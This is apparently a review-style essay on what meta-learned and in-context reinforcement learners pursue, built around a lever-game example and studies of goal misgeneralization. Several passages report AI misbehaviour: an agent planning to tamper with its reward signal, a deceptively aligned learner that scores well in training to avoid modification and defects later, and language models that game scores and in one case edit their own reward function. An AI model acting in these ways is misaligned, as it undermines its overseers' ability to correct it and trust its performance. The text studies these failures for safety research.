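**Asking for predictions** is the simplest test. A network can have a second output, trained under log-loss to predict the next payment, and its first prediction for the uncertain lever would give the probability of a good task. This test also assumes that the network uses the same beliefs to choose actions. That assumption could fail, because the prediction output would learn the training frequency even if the part that picks levers used only a stored table. In the design that Kuo and colleagues tested, the acting network receives its information from the predicting one, which makes the assumption more plausible.

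**Telling the learner the frequencies** removes its prior from the comparison, so any remaining difference comes from its values. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) proposed a test of this kind in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, which requires a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those they would have under a hypothetical probability distribution. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* points out that the result depends on which hypothetical distribution is chosen, and that this choice is arbitrary, so the test doesn't guarantee a unique prior. A related system by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one. In the version presented in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), the person also ranks lotteries over combinations of a state and a prize, like the choice in the table between 1 in a good task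 and 2 in a bad one.

Both proposals assume that hypothetical choices reflect the same values as real ones. They also require a frozen network to take in the stated frequency, and most networks can't. A network trained across many priors, as in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, could receive it as earlier trials from the same source.

**Letting the learner influence its task** works for a similar reason. The weighted learner would give up more to be in a good task, because rewards there count for more. Baccelli proves a general version of this, building on a result from 1961. If the decision-maker can bring about enough different distributions over states, and the value of a payment in a state doesn't depend on which action led to that state, only one combination of beliefs and values fits its choices. With two tasks, two different distributions are enough. The theorem also assumes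 that all ways of exerting the influence are equally burdensome to the decision-maker.

**Changing the discount factor** helps to distinguish reward for an action itself from reward for its consequences. It doesn't distinguish the plain learner from the weighted one, because discounting applies to all returns in a task and the constants still cancel. If a frozen network has no discount factor to adjust, an experimenter would have to train two networks and assume that both ended up with the same reward. Rawat and Rust similarly report that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both rewards and discount factors.

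**Examining the network's internals** could distinguish its prior from its objective if it stores beliefs and values separately. Researchers could then change a stored probability and check whether the network's predictions and choices both shift, or change a stored value and check whether only its choices shift. The draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* supports the idea that there can be a difference to find, arguing that two descriptions of an agent can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

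But a learner may not represent its prior and objective separately. To play the lever game, it needs only the odds of a good task multiplied by the extra weight on that task's payments. This product is 0.25 for both the plain and the weighted learner. A program could store 0.25, update it by Bayes' rule after each pull, and explore in a ten-pull trial because 0.25 is above the cut-off of 0.15. It would play perfectly without representing the odds and the weight separately. Training on reward doesn't favour separating them, so one should expect a network to represent only the product unless it also has to make predictions.

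Some predictions can be made without separating the prior from the objective. Rawat and Rust describe recent work showing that certain forecasts about changed environments are the same under every combination of rewards and beliefs that fits the data. In the lever game, these include forecasts for any change to the payments or the length of the trial, as long as the learner remains optimal and its prior and weights don't change. Inferred rewards can also be useful in practice. Google Maps engineers fitted a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Such a model doesn't have to recover what drivers truly want if it only recommends routes on roads much like those in the data.

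## Does it pursue the reward of the task at hand or something that accompanied reward in training?

In training, a network can score just as well by pursuing something that always accompanies reward as by pursuing the reward itself. The three main candidates for what a meta-learned learner pursues are the outcome that the designers reward, the reward input that signals that outcome, and any cue that predicts it. Telling them apart requires a situation where they no longer coincide. In the most instructive case so far, an agent kept following its guide even though its reward input signaled repeated penalties.

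### The payment, the number and the lamp

In the lever game, the outcome is the payment, the reward input is the number that reaches the network after each pull, and the cue is the lamp. A learner trained with p = 0.2 tries the uncertain lever first. Suppose that lever now pays 0 but still lights the lamp. If the learner follows reward, it gets 0 on the first pull, switches to the steady lever and collects 0.6 on each of the other nine pulls, for a total of 5.4. If it follows the lamp, it stays with the uncertain lever for all ten pulls and earns 0.

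(A learner that valued only the lamp would have no reason to pull the steady lever in a bad task, because that lever never lights it. The lamp-follower here counts a lit lamp as worth 1 and a steady pull as worth 0.6, so it makes every training choice correctly.)

Training reward doesn't favour either learner. The lamp lights exactly when the uncertain lever gives reward, so either signal is enough to identify the task, and a network that uses only one can still earn the maximum. Which signal it relies on may depend on something incidental, such as which is easier to learn.

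It is harder to tell whether a learner pursues the payment or the number. Suppose the uncertain lever pays 0 and the lamp stays dark, but a faulty wire makes the number read 1. A learner that pursues the number will stay with that lever, and so will a learner that pursues payments if the number is its only source of information about them. Their behavior can differ only if the learner that pursues payments has other evidence that the number is false.

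The lamp test has a similar weakness. A learner that stays with the lit lever may value the lamp itself, or it may value payments and treat the lamp as better evidence of them than the number. No training task combined a lit lamp with a payment of 0, so a history containing both has zero probability under every training task, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which signal to believe.

### An agent that kept following its guide

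Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained agents at DeepMind to pick up a task by watching someone who already knows it. Each agent moves through a simulated landscape with hills, obstacles and several coloured spheres. Each episode has a random circular order of the spheres, and the agent gets +1 for entering the next sphere in that order and −1 for entering a wrong one. The first sphere it enters always gives +1, and it can follow the order in either direction. The agent isn't told the order, and with five spheres a random guess is right one time in twelve.

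The agent has the same basic design as the networks of Wang's and Duan's groups. It has a recurrent memory, which the researchers reset at the start of each episode, and it receives the previous reward as an input. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), a later journal version, describes such training as building approximately Bayes-optimal behaviour into the weights.

In training, the agent was partnered with a bot programmed to enter the spheres in the correct order. The bot appeared and disappeared during the episode, so the agent did best by following it and remembering the route for when it was gone. Rewards depended only on the spheres the agent entered, so following the bot earned nothing in itself. The researchers added a second training signal that pushed the network to keep track of where its partner was. In a simpler version of the task, agents trained without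 that signal scored nothing, and agents trained without a partner learned to avoid the spheres.

The trained agent followed its partner very faithfully. Each order could be walked in either of two directions for the same reward, but in 1,000 test trials, every complete correct circuit the agent made went in the direction its partner had shown.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested what happens when the partner is wrong. They put the agent in worlds with five spheres, kept the partner visible throughout, and ran 100 random seeds for each kind of partner. With the usual expert, the agent typically visited the spheres correctly on its first try. They also paired it with a bot that moved randomly and an "anti-expert" that always went to an incorrect next sphere, and the agent kept following its partner. With the anti-expert, it scored far worse than a random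 policy, which usually earns 0 or 1, as does standing still. Under the scoring rules, following an anti-expert for ten visits earns 1 for the first and loses 1 for each of the other nine, a total of −8.

The agent's reward input included every one of those penalties. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) concluded in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a post on DeepMind's website, that the agent competently pursued the goal "follow the red agent" instead of the intended one. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system's capabilities carry over to a new situation but its goal doesn't. They contrast it with an ordinary breakdown, such as when they turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map.

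The researchers had not set out to produce this failure. Their follow-up post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, says that the cultural-transmission agent showed the wrong goal without any adjustment, while some of their other examples needed a good deal of it before the wrong goal showed up cleanly.

The penalties also contained enough information to solve the task. Five spheres allow twelve different circuits, ignoring direction. Suppose the anti-expert leads the agent from sphere A to B, then C, then D. The penalty at B shows that A and B are not neighbours, which leaves six circuits. The penalty at C leaves two, and the penalty at D leaves one, A–C–E–B–D. A learner that treated each penalty as evidence of a wrong move could have worked out the correct order after the fourth sphere.

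### A wrong goal or a wrong belief?

The agent may have learned to imitate its partner as an end in itself. Or it may pursue reward, as intended, but have an implicit prior that assigns almost no probability to misleading partners. The ambiguity between prior and objective therefore also arises in a real trained network.

The second explanation fits the training tasks. Bhoopchand and colleagues write that the agent had met only near-perfect experts. They varied seven features of the tasks as training went on, including the size of the world, the density of obstacles, the bot's speed and how often it disappeared, but none of these made the bot lead the agent round in a wrong order. The bot's movements contained no deliberate noise either. (The agent coped well when the researchers added some at test time. It could still learn and recall the route with up to 30% noise, presumably because a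 wobbling guide still ends up at the right spheres.)

Giving misleading partners almost no prior weight would not explain the behaviour. Suppose that a learner gives them a prior probability of one in a million, and that an agent following a reliable partner incurs a penalty by mistake at 5% of spheres. Each penalty then multiplies the odds that the partner is misleading by about 20. Five in a row multiply them by 3.2 million, which makes a misleading partner about three times as probable as a reliable one. A Bayesian learner with this prior would therefore stop following within a handful of spheres. To keep following, it would need to give misleading partners a weight of exactly zero, as they had in training, so that it attributed every penalty to its own mistakes.

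One result is hard to explain even with a weight of zero. Bhoopchand and colleagues plotted an episode in which the bot led the agent correctly for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect route, and the agent followed it. By then the agent had collected rewards for the correct circuit, and in other episodes it could continue a remembered circuit after the bot had gone. In training the order never changed during an episode. For a learner pursuing reward, the earlier rewards and the new penalties therefore both favoured the old circuit, and only the bot's example favoured the new one. Such a learner may still have relied on partners more than on all this evidence, and this was a single episode, but imitation explains the result more simply.

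Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system is capable of the intended task, which they provisionally define as being able to learn it quickly with a little extra tuning. This agent couldn't find the order without a partner. In an easier version of the task, agents learned first to follow, then to remember, and finally to experiment by themselves, but the researchers kept raising the difficulty for the main agent so that following stayed worthwhile. Even so, the main agent had better options than following the anti-expert. It could have avoided the spheres without penalty, and in the episode with the switch it already had a good route to fall back on.

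Other evidence counts against the simplest wrong-goal explanation, that the agent's goal was to stay near the bot. When the bot showed an incorrect route and then disappeared, the agent kept repeating that route alone. The agent may have believed that this route was the rewarded one, or had a broader goal of reproducing whatever the bot demonstrated.

Bhoopchand and colleagues also found a single unit in the network's memory that became active whenever the agent entered a sphere. Penalties weakened this activity when the agent was alone, but not when its partner was present. They suggest that the unit signals an expectation of reward. If they are right, the partner's presence kept the agent falsely expecting reward despite the penalties. But they identified the unit by how its activity varied, and the activity of a unit that registered successful imitation might vary in much the same way.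 They didn't report altering the unit to see whether the agent's choices changed.

A third explanation is that the network may have learned to follow the partner if it is visible and otherwise repeat the last route, without having a goal or a belief about partners. These two reactions would have earned nearly full reward in training, and they account for every result above, including the agent's failure when it never had a partner. This would still be goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition, which concerns the task that the behaviour can be viewed as solving and doesn't require the network to represent a goal. It is therefore fair to describe the agent's behavioural objective as imitation, but its mesa-objective, if it has one, remains unknown.

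### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A better test could use the network's estimate of future reward, which it was trained to produce from the same memory it uses to choose actions. Researchers could record that estimate while the agent follows an anti-expert. If the estimate stays high after several penalties, the network is wrongly predicting what following will earn. If it drops and the agent follows anyway, something other than expected reward is directing the agent. However, the part of the network that chooses actions doesn't use the estimate when it acts, so the two could disagree even in a network with no goal of its own.

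A purely behavioural test would extend the episode in which the partner changed its route. The experimenter would let the agent complete a varying number of rewarded circuits alone, then bring the partner back on a wrong route. A learner that weighs evidence about reward should become less likely to follow the partner as its number of successful circuits increases, whereas that number should make no difference to an imitator.

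Retraining the agent with some misleading partners would correct a false prior about partners and also penalise imitation for its own sake. The agent should improve in either case, so improvement wouldn't show whether it had been pursuing the task's reward or imitation itself.

Shah and colleagues used a neater control on another agent, trained on a video game where the coin it had to collect was always at the far end of the level. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's rewards hardly changed, so it had evidently been heading for the end of the level rather than the coin. The same method would work on the lever game. Disconnecting either the lamp or the reward input in ordinary tasks, and seeing which loss disrupts the learner, would show which signal it relies on, but not whether it values that signal or uses it as evidence.

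### Could the learner pursue the number itself?

The cultural-transmission agent paid too little attention to its reward input. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) describe the opposite danger in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They consider an advanced agent that learns its goal from the rewards it receives and makes plans in an unfamiliar environment. People send it a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to work out what. One hypothesis is that the satisfactory thing was the sending of the reward itself, and the paper says that "no observation can refute that".

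In the lever game, the two hypotheses are that payments matter and that the number on the wire matters. In training the number always equals the payment, so both hypotheses fit every observation equally well, and updating by Bayes' rule leaves their odds at the prior value. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a fundamental ambiguity in the data about the agent's goal.

The ambiguity can give the agent a reason to tamper. Suppose that a planner knows it is in a bad task with ten pulls left, and that it could spend one of them on a switch that makes the number read 1 from then on. If only the number matters, using the switch is worth 9, compared with 6 for ten steady pulls. If only payments matter, the switch costs one steady pull and leaves 5.4. With a probability q that the number is what matters, the switch is worth

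9q + 5.4(1 − q) = 5.4 + 3.6q,

which exceeds 6 if q is above one sixth. With a hundred pulls left, q only has to be above 0.015. Trying the switch wouldn't resolve the question, because both hypotheses predict that the number will then read 1.

In an article carried by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude from their version of this argument that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion rests on further assumptions about how capable the agent is and what it can do to protect its reward. The lever calculation depends on the narrower assumption that the agent treats its goal as unknown, compares hypotheses about it, and plans accordingly.

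An inner learner partly fits that description because it uses its reward input to infer which task it faces, but it may not plan. The program with a list of cut-offs uses the same input and plays just as well, but the switch isn't among its options and it has no way to evaluate it. The argument is strongest for a learner that searches over many possible actions, including some that training never offered.

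### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputed a common assumption behind such arguments in *Reward is not the optimization target*, a forum post from July 2022, a month before Cohen's paper came out. He disputed the idea that a reinforcement-learning agent wants reward because it receives it. Turner pointed out that reward is a number the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights, strengthening whatever computations led to the reward. Those computations may be about coins, doors or levers, and training doesn't guarantee that the finished network represents reward at all, let alone values it.

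Whether an agent pursues reward or something that accompanied it in training affects how likely the agent is to tamper with its reward channel. Training can teach tampering only if the agent tampers at some point and the resulting reward strengthens the habit. An agent that has already come to value something that accompanied reward, such as payments, has no particular reason to try. If it understood that tampering would change its future aims, it might even have a reason to avoid it.

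Turner's argument establishes only that pursuing reward is one of several possible results of training, so a trained network might still pursue it. The argument is consistent with Cohen's reasoning about an agent that forms hypotheses about its goal and uses them to plan. The two sides disagree mainly about whether training tends to produce such an agent.

### What changes when reward is also an observation

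One part of Turner's argument, that an ordinary network might have no representation of reward, is weaker for a memory-based meta-learner, which still receives reward as an input after training. The networks that Wang's group trained on bandit tasks performed at chance without the reward input, so the full network must have been using it. Reward is therefore at least available for such a network to pursue. But the network could use reward as evidence without valuing it, as a doctor uses a thermometer reading without valuing the reading itself.

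Turner's point about training also applies less well to an inner learner. Suppose deployment adds a third lever, which pays nothing but makes the number read 1. An ordinary network with frozen weights can't acquire a habit of pulling it, but an inner learner might, because outer training taught it to adapt to the reward input. If its learned rule is general enough to amount to "repeat whatever raised the number", one accidental pull could be enough. This behaviour would be a practical problem, but it wouldn't show that the learner valued the number, because a learner that wanted payments and trusted the number would make the same mistake.

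The cultural-transmission agent shows that a network given reward as an input won't necessarily respond to it. It may differ from the bandit players because it had less need for that input in training. A bandit player can find out which arm is better only from its rewards. The cultural-transmission agent could instead follow a partner that was always right, so checking the partner's example against the rewards would have gained it almost nothing. In general, one should expect a network to rely on the reward input where other observations couldn't replace it in training, and to use it less reliably elsewhere.

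The agents that learned to experiment by themselves offer a way to check this. They performed the same kind of task in an easier world and could find the correct order without a partner, so they must have used their rewards. If such an agent abandoned an anti-expert after a few penalties, that would support the idea that a network attends to whatever it needed in training. If it kept following, seeing a partner would seem to override its ability to find the order from rewards.

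### Language models that adapt to scores

A language model can also adapt with its weights frozen, by using what is in its prompt. Shah and colleagues found a simple case of a model continuing to do something that had accompanied success. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknown variables, and the computer in the example asked the user for both values before answering. With one or three unknowns, Gopher generalised correctly. With none, it still asked a question before answering. For example, when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?"

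A natural explanation is that the model falsely believed the task called for a question to the user. All ten examples included one, which is some evidence for that belief. But the prompt said that the computer gives the value of the expression when it knows the values of all the variables, so the model gave the pattern in the examples too much weight relative to the instruction. The examples contained no scores, so the model was not seeking reward.

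*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid et al., 2024) let GPT-4o, o1-preview and two smaller models attempt a task, see their reward, reflect on it and try again, without changing their weights. The models sometimes found ways to raise the score that defeated the purpose of the task. After being trained on high-scoring answers produced this way, GPT-4o mini in some cases edited its own reward function. These models are now old, but the experiment showed that adaptation within a prompt can uncover such strategies where a single attempt wouldn't.

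Scores in a prompt can also lead to real improvement. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) repeatedly showed a model its previous answers with a numerical score for each, and its later answers improved on several kinds of task, including number puzzles and creative writing. If the score measures quality accurately, a model will improve whether it pursues quality or the score.

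These scores are less directly related to the models' training than the rewards in the bandit experiments were. A bandit player learned what its reward input meant because the same number determined its outer return. A language model has also been trained on a great deal of text about scores, tests and grades, and a low score followed by a request to try again can look like an instruction to raise the score. A person who thought the user wanted a higher score might also try to raise it.

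Language models make one of the missing experiments easier. A frozen bandit network can't be told that its reward signal is faulty, but a language model can. Researchers could tell a model that the scorer is broken, say what the user needs, and keep showing it scores that reward something else. If the model understood the message and still tried to raise the score, it would be pursuing the score itself, or at least acting on a habit of raising it that its beliefs about the user don't explain.

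## Does it pursue the return that training maximised?

The outer return is an average of task returns, so on the training tasks a learner never has to choose between maximising the outer return and maximising the return in its current task. Suppose a learner has pulled the uncertain lever, received 0, and now knows that it is in a bad task. Switching to the steady lever is best both for its reward in this task and for the average over all tasks, because its remaining pulls affect that average only through the reward it gets in bad tasks. The two aims also agree on the first pull, when the learner doesn't yet know the task, because its expected return in the current task, with each kind of task weighted by its prior probability, is the outer return.

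A third description, that the learner minimises cumulative regret, fits equally well. Duan and colleagues note that this is equivalent to maximising return over a trial. The return of a policy that knew the task from the start is fixed, so anything that raises the average return lowers the average regret by the same amount.

Differences appear only when the trial changes, for example if it lasts longer or shorter than in training, if later rewards count for more or less, or if actions in one trial affect the next.

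### A horizon built into the weights

In the lever game, exploring raises the expected return over ten pulls if p is above about 0.13, but over three pulls p must be above one third. When p = 0.2, a learner trained on ten-pull trials tries the uncertain lever first. If someone cuts the run to three pulls without warning, trying that lever earns 3 in a good task and 1.2 in a bad one, an average of 1.56, while three pulls of the steady lever would earn 1.8. The learner still explores because nothing in its input distinguishes the short run from a normal one.

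This behaviour is consistent with a learner that puts the return from training ahead of the reward in front of it, but also with one that pursues only the reward in the current run and expects ten pulls. To distinguish the two, the experimenter needs a way to tell the learner how long the run will be. A network can learn to use that information if its training trials vary in length and a display shows the number of pulls left. If every training trial started with ten pulls left, a display reading "3" before the first pull is a new situation, and optimality in training doesn't determine how the network will respond.

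A learner can also explore too little. One trained on three-pull trials with p = 0.2 never explores. If it still doesn't explore in a ten-pull run, it earns 6 instead of 6.32.

Discounting has the same effect as shortening the trial. If a reward k steps away counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one, the sum S = 1 + γ + γ² + … replaces the number of pulls in the threshold formula, giving 0.6/(0.4S + 0.6). An endless trial with γ = 0.9 has S = 10, so its threshold is again about 0.13. With ten pulls and γ = 0.5, S is about 2 and the threshold is 0.43, so a learner with p = 0.2 would no longer explore.

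The return that training maximised may therefore differ from the one researchers report. Duan and colleagues reported undiscounted total rewards on their bandits, but trained the networks with a discount factor of 0.99. In a 500-pull trial, a reward on the last pull then counts less than 1% as much as the same reward on the first. A perfectly trained network would act as if only about the next hundred pulls mattered, and might explore too little to earn the highest total. This could explain part of the trained networks' shortfall against the Gittins index with fifty arms and 500 pulls. Duan and colleagues attributed the shortfall to the outer training algorithm, but their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

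### Giving up reward in early episodes

Duan's method maximises total reward across all the episodes in a trial, so exploration needs no separate reward. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the need to explore as implicit in this objective, because what the agent learns early raises its reward in later episodes.

Suppose the ten-pull lever game consists of five episodes of two pulls each. If training scored each episode separately, exploring would raise the expected return only if p were at least 0.43. If training adds up all ten pulls, the threshold is 0.13. With p = 0.2, the learner that is optimal for the ten-pull total explores, and it earns an average of 0.88 in the first episode instead of the 1.2 it could have had without exploring. Over the other four episodes, it earns an average of 0.64 more than it would have without exploring. An observer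 who assumed that the agent was maximising each episode's return separately would conclude that exploring in the first episode was a mistake.

Duan's team trained a network to find a target in a maze, with two episodes per maze. In its best run, successful searches took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, and in 91.7% of mazes the second was no longer than the first. The network had clearly learned to use information from the first episode in the second. But this is weak evidence that it gave up reward in the first episode to gain more later, since finding the target quickly was also the best policy for the first episode alone. In Norman and Clune's bandit, where exploring reduced immediate reward, a network of this kind failed to learn to make that trade. Real networks may therefore maximise reward over a shorter horizon than the one in their training objective.

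The maze results also count against a very literal reading of the objective. When Duan's team ran the network for five episodes, it still reached the target in over 99% of the small mazes in each of the three extra episodes, taking about 43 steps. If it pursued only the total reward from the first two episodes, it would have had no reason to do so. Pursuing reward in the current maze would explain the result, and so would a learned routine for returning to a remembered place.

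### When training rewards effects beyond the trial

In the standard set-up, nothing the learner does in one trial affects the next. Many real systems lack this separation. For example, the articles a news recommender shows today affect who visits tomorrow and what they want to read.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether adding an outer loop to training could make a learner exploit changes that it causes in its own future inputs. They call such a change "auto-induced distributional shift", and they call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it weren't there.

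The main outer loop was population-based training, which differs from the outer training of a memory-based learner. Population-based training trains many learners on one problem at the same time. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, including their weights, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

In one test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating cut its immediate reward by 0.5 but raised its next reward by 1. Always cooperating earned 0 per step, and always defecting earned −0.5. The inner training algorithm had a discount factor of zero, so it ignored future reward and the agent should have learned to defect. Without an outer loop, it nearly always defected. With population-based training as the outer loop, agents often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations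 (up to 1,000 learners) with frequent copying.

In a second test, the learner had to predict two random numbers with an average of zero, so its best guess was zero for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other at the next step, which made future errors smaller. Ordinary training led to guesses near zero, while population-based training often led to guesses above 0.5.

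The agent in the prisoner's dilemma had a policy with only one adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting. It had no memory and received no observations, so it couldn't have represented future reward or wanted it. It still behaved as if it were investing in the future, because the outer loop kept copying agents that were benefiting from earlier cooperation. An outer loop can therefore lengthen the horizon of a learner's behaviour without giving the learner a goal.

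Krueger and colleagues found evidence for two mechanisms that can lead agents to cooperate. The first is that the outer loop optimises over a longer period. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised reward summed over the last T steps, agents learned to cooperate only if T was greater than 1. The second is a misleading correlation. An agent that usually repeats its last move will mostly cooperate after having cooperated, so cooperation appears to increase immediate reward. They tested this with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, using a discount factor of zero and no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent settled on cooperating most of the time. This happened only when the researchers chose the starting state and gave the agent an invented first memory, so the result shows that cooperation can arise this way, but not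 that it typically does.

They also simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user type an article increased its interest in similar ones, and users became more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top article interested them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of users and their interests faster. When recommenders were compared at equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training if accuracy was over 60%, and less if it was lower. This pattern held only if the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often real recommenders would do this.

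Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner invests in one copy, another learner gets the benefit. This reduced cooperation and inflated guesses to nearly the levels seen without an outer loop, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time in populations of ten with copying after every step. It also prevented the Q-learning failures. It didn't noticeably reduce the changes to users in the recommender simulation. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies drift apart, and the best recommendations in one may be wrong for another.

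The same issue could arise with a memory-based learner if its trials were connected. Suppose it could spend the last pull of a trial on a maintenance lever, which raised the chance that the next task was good from 0.2 to 0.5. The learner would forgo a reward of at most 1 and add about 1.3 to the expected return of the next trial. It should never pull this lever if training credits each action only with later rewards from the same trial, but an outer loop that selects learners by their total reward over many trials should favour learners that pull it. So to know what return training maximised, one has to know which rewards affected which weight changes.

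A later forum post, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, applies the prisoner's-dilemma test to language models. A commenter objected that a model might only be simulating someone who plans ahead, and suggested testing it on material far from its training data, perhaps in an invented language. The objection is a good one because plenty of text recommends cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so a model could cooperate even if training never rewarded it for changing its future inputs.

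### A goal that reaches past training

A learner might also maximise the outer return only as a means to something else, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer has an objective that differs from the training objective, but it understands that training will modify it if it scores badly. It therefore scores well until it no longer expects to be modified.

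In one example, training rewards an agent in a small grid for reaching corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the agent only after the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both of the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the remaining three.

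For this to happen, the learner's objective has to extend past the next change to its weights, or the learner would have no reason to protect it. The learner also needs some model of what training selects for, and it has to expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

The implicit prior could help with the second of these requirements. Information about which tasks are likely improves a learner's score, so training favours learners that encode it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an advanced mesa-optimizer might examine its own prior over tasks and infer that it had been selected to perform them. A lever-pulling network has almost nothing to examine, since it may retain only whether p is above or below 0.13. A model that reads text about machine learning could learn about training from its inputs instead.

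Of the requirements, a long-range objective is the one a meta-learned learner seems least likely to meet. If training scores each trial separately and wipes the memory in between, it never rewards concern for what happens after the trial. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would encourage such an objective, and that the most plausible case is when actions have lasting consequences across episodes. But separate scoring doesn't penalise a long-range objective if the learner behaves in training as it would with a short-range one. "Light the lamp as often as possible" may even be simpler to represent than the same objective with a limit of ten pulls.

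Deception may also take more computation, because the learner has to look for opportunities to stop cooperating as well as perform the task. Hubinger and colleagues reply that the extra computation could be small on a complex task. Training might also correct the objective before the learner understood enough to protect it, but they think the understanding could come first, especially in a system that keeps memories between episodes. Wiping the memory after each trial would remove that advantage.

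They are concerned mainly because many objectives lead to good behaviour on the training tasks, and most of these differ from the intended objective on other tasks. Once a learner cooperates fully to avoid being modified, its own objective no longer affects its score, so training puts little pressure on that objective to change. They describe their analysis of which outcome is more likely as speculative.

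A learner that pursues the task reward and a perfect deceiver would both behave Bayes-optimally in training, so observing optimal behaviour does not change the odds between them. The probability of deception depends on which kind of learner training tends to produce, which cannot be inferred from the outer return.

Optimality rules out clumsier versions. An agent that couldn't tell which episode it was in might gamble by sometimes going to B, but it would lose return in training. Optimality also limits when a perfect deceiver could act. A frozen network's choices depend only on its history, so if it is optimal after every history that training can produce, it can't start behaving worse until it meets one that training couldn't produce, such as an eleventh pull in the lever game. Hubinger and colleagues list a longer run and a move from simulation to the real world among the differences from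 training that such a system could detect, and they doubt that designers could remove every such difference. Real training is also only nearly optimal, so a deceiver could misbehave after very rare training histories while losing little return.

### Learners trained only to imitate

For some inner learners, outer training didn't maximise a return at all. They still learn from reward in new tasks.

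Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms on many tasks and recorded everything from the first clumsy attempts to the final skilled ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the record so far, using a log-loss that did not depend on how much reward the transformer earned.

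The trained transformer improved by trial and error on new tasks. In one environment, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a dark room. It did nearly optimally after training on fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions. In the dark rooms, it eventually matched a network trained with Duan's method, which does maximise return. A transformer trained only on expert play, with no record of learning, failed to improve in most settings. The trained transformer became nearly optimal only when it could use two to four episodes of experience.

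Such a learner may not take the task distribution as its prior over tasks. In one experiment, Laskin and colleagues trained a network to imitate recorded runs of UCB, the hand-written bandit method, which chooses its next arm from the results so far without assuming that any arm is likelier to be good. UCB's next choice depends only on the record, whichever task produced it, so the optimal imitator copies UCB however the tasks are weighted. In training, odd-numbered arms were the better ones 95% of the time. When the researchers reversed this, the imitator still did nearly as well as UCB, while the network trained with Duan's method did well only on bandits like those in its training.

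The imitators sometimes learned faster than their teachers. In one such case, imitation alone could explain the speed, without the imitator trying to earn more, because the researchers had kept only every tenth episode of the teacher's record. An accurate imitator of that record has to make as much progress in one episode as the teacher made in ten.

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, removed the learning histories as well. They gave a transformer some experience from a task and trained it to predict the best action, using labels from a policy with access to the task's identity. They call it a Decision-Pretrained Transformer. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats this as one case of a broader framework in which one algorithm gathers the experience and an expert algorithm supplies the actions to imitate.

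A network that perfectly fits this training data performs Thompson sampling with the task distribution as its prior, as do the expert-predicting networks that Ortega and colleagues describe. Lee and colleagues' proof, which also covers tasks with several states, assumes that the method used to gather the experience had no information about the task beyond what it had observed. For longer tasks, the proof also requires a slight change to the training. On five-armed bandits, their network matched UCB and Thompson sampling, although nobody had trained it to explore.

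Whether it explores depends on how its users turn predictions into actions. With p = 0.2 in the lever game, it explores one time in five if the user samples from its first prediction, and never if the user always takes the most probable action. These are the average totals for a full trial and for a run that ends without warning after three pulls:

| Learner | Ten pulls | Three pulls |
|---|---|---|
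| Trained to maximise return over ten pulls | 6.32 | 1.56 |
| Trained to predict the best lever, with sampled choices | 6.09 | 1.65 |
| Trained to predict the best lever, with the most probable choice | 6.00 | 1.80 |

A learner trained to predict the best lever has no built-in horizon, because the correct label doesn't depend on how many pulls are left. If it samples its choice from its predictions and hasn't yet tried the uncertain lever, it still has a 20% chance of trying it on the last pull, when the result can't inform a later pull.

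The reward-seeking behaviour of these learners comes from their teachers or labels, which someone chose by maximising reward. Where the teacher falls short of the maximum, an imitator that departed from it to get more reward would generally have a higher training loss, so training discourages this. For example, if the teacher always tries the uncertain lever first, a perfect imitator would do the same with p = 0.1, although a perfect return-maximiser would leave that lever alone.

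## What does optimal behaviour in training guarantee on other tasks?

Optimal behaviour in training limits how much a learner can lose if deployment changes only how often familiar tasks occur, but not how much it can lose on tasks that training never included. This limit applies whatever the learner pursues, whether it seeks the payments or follows the lamp.

### When familiar tasks become more or less common

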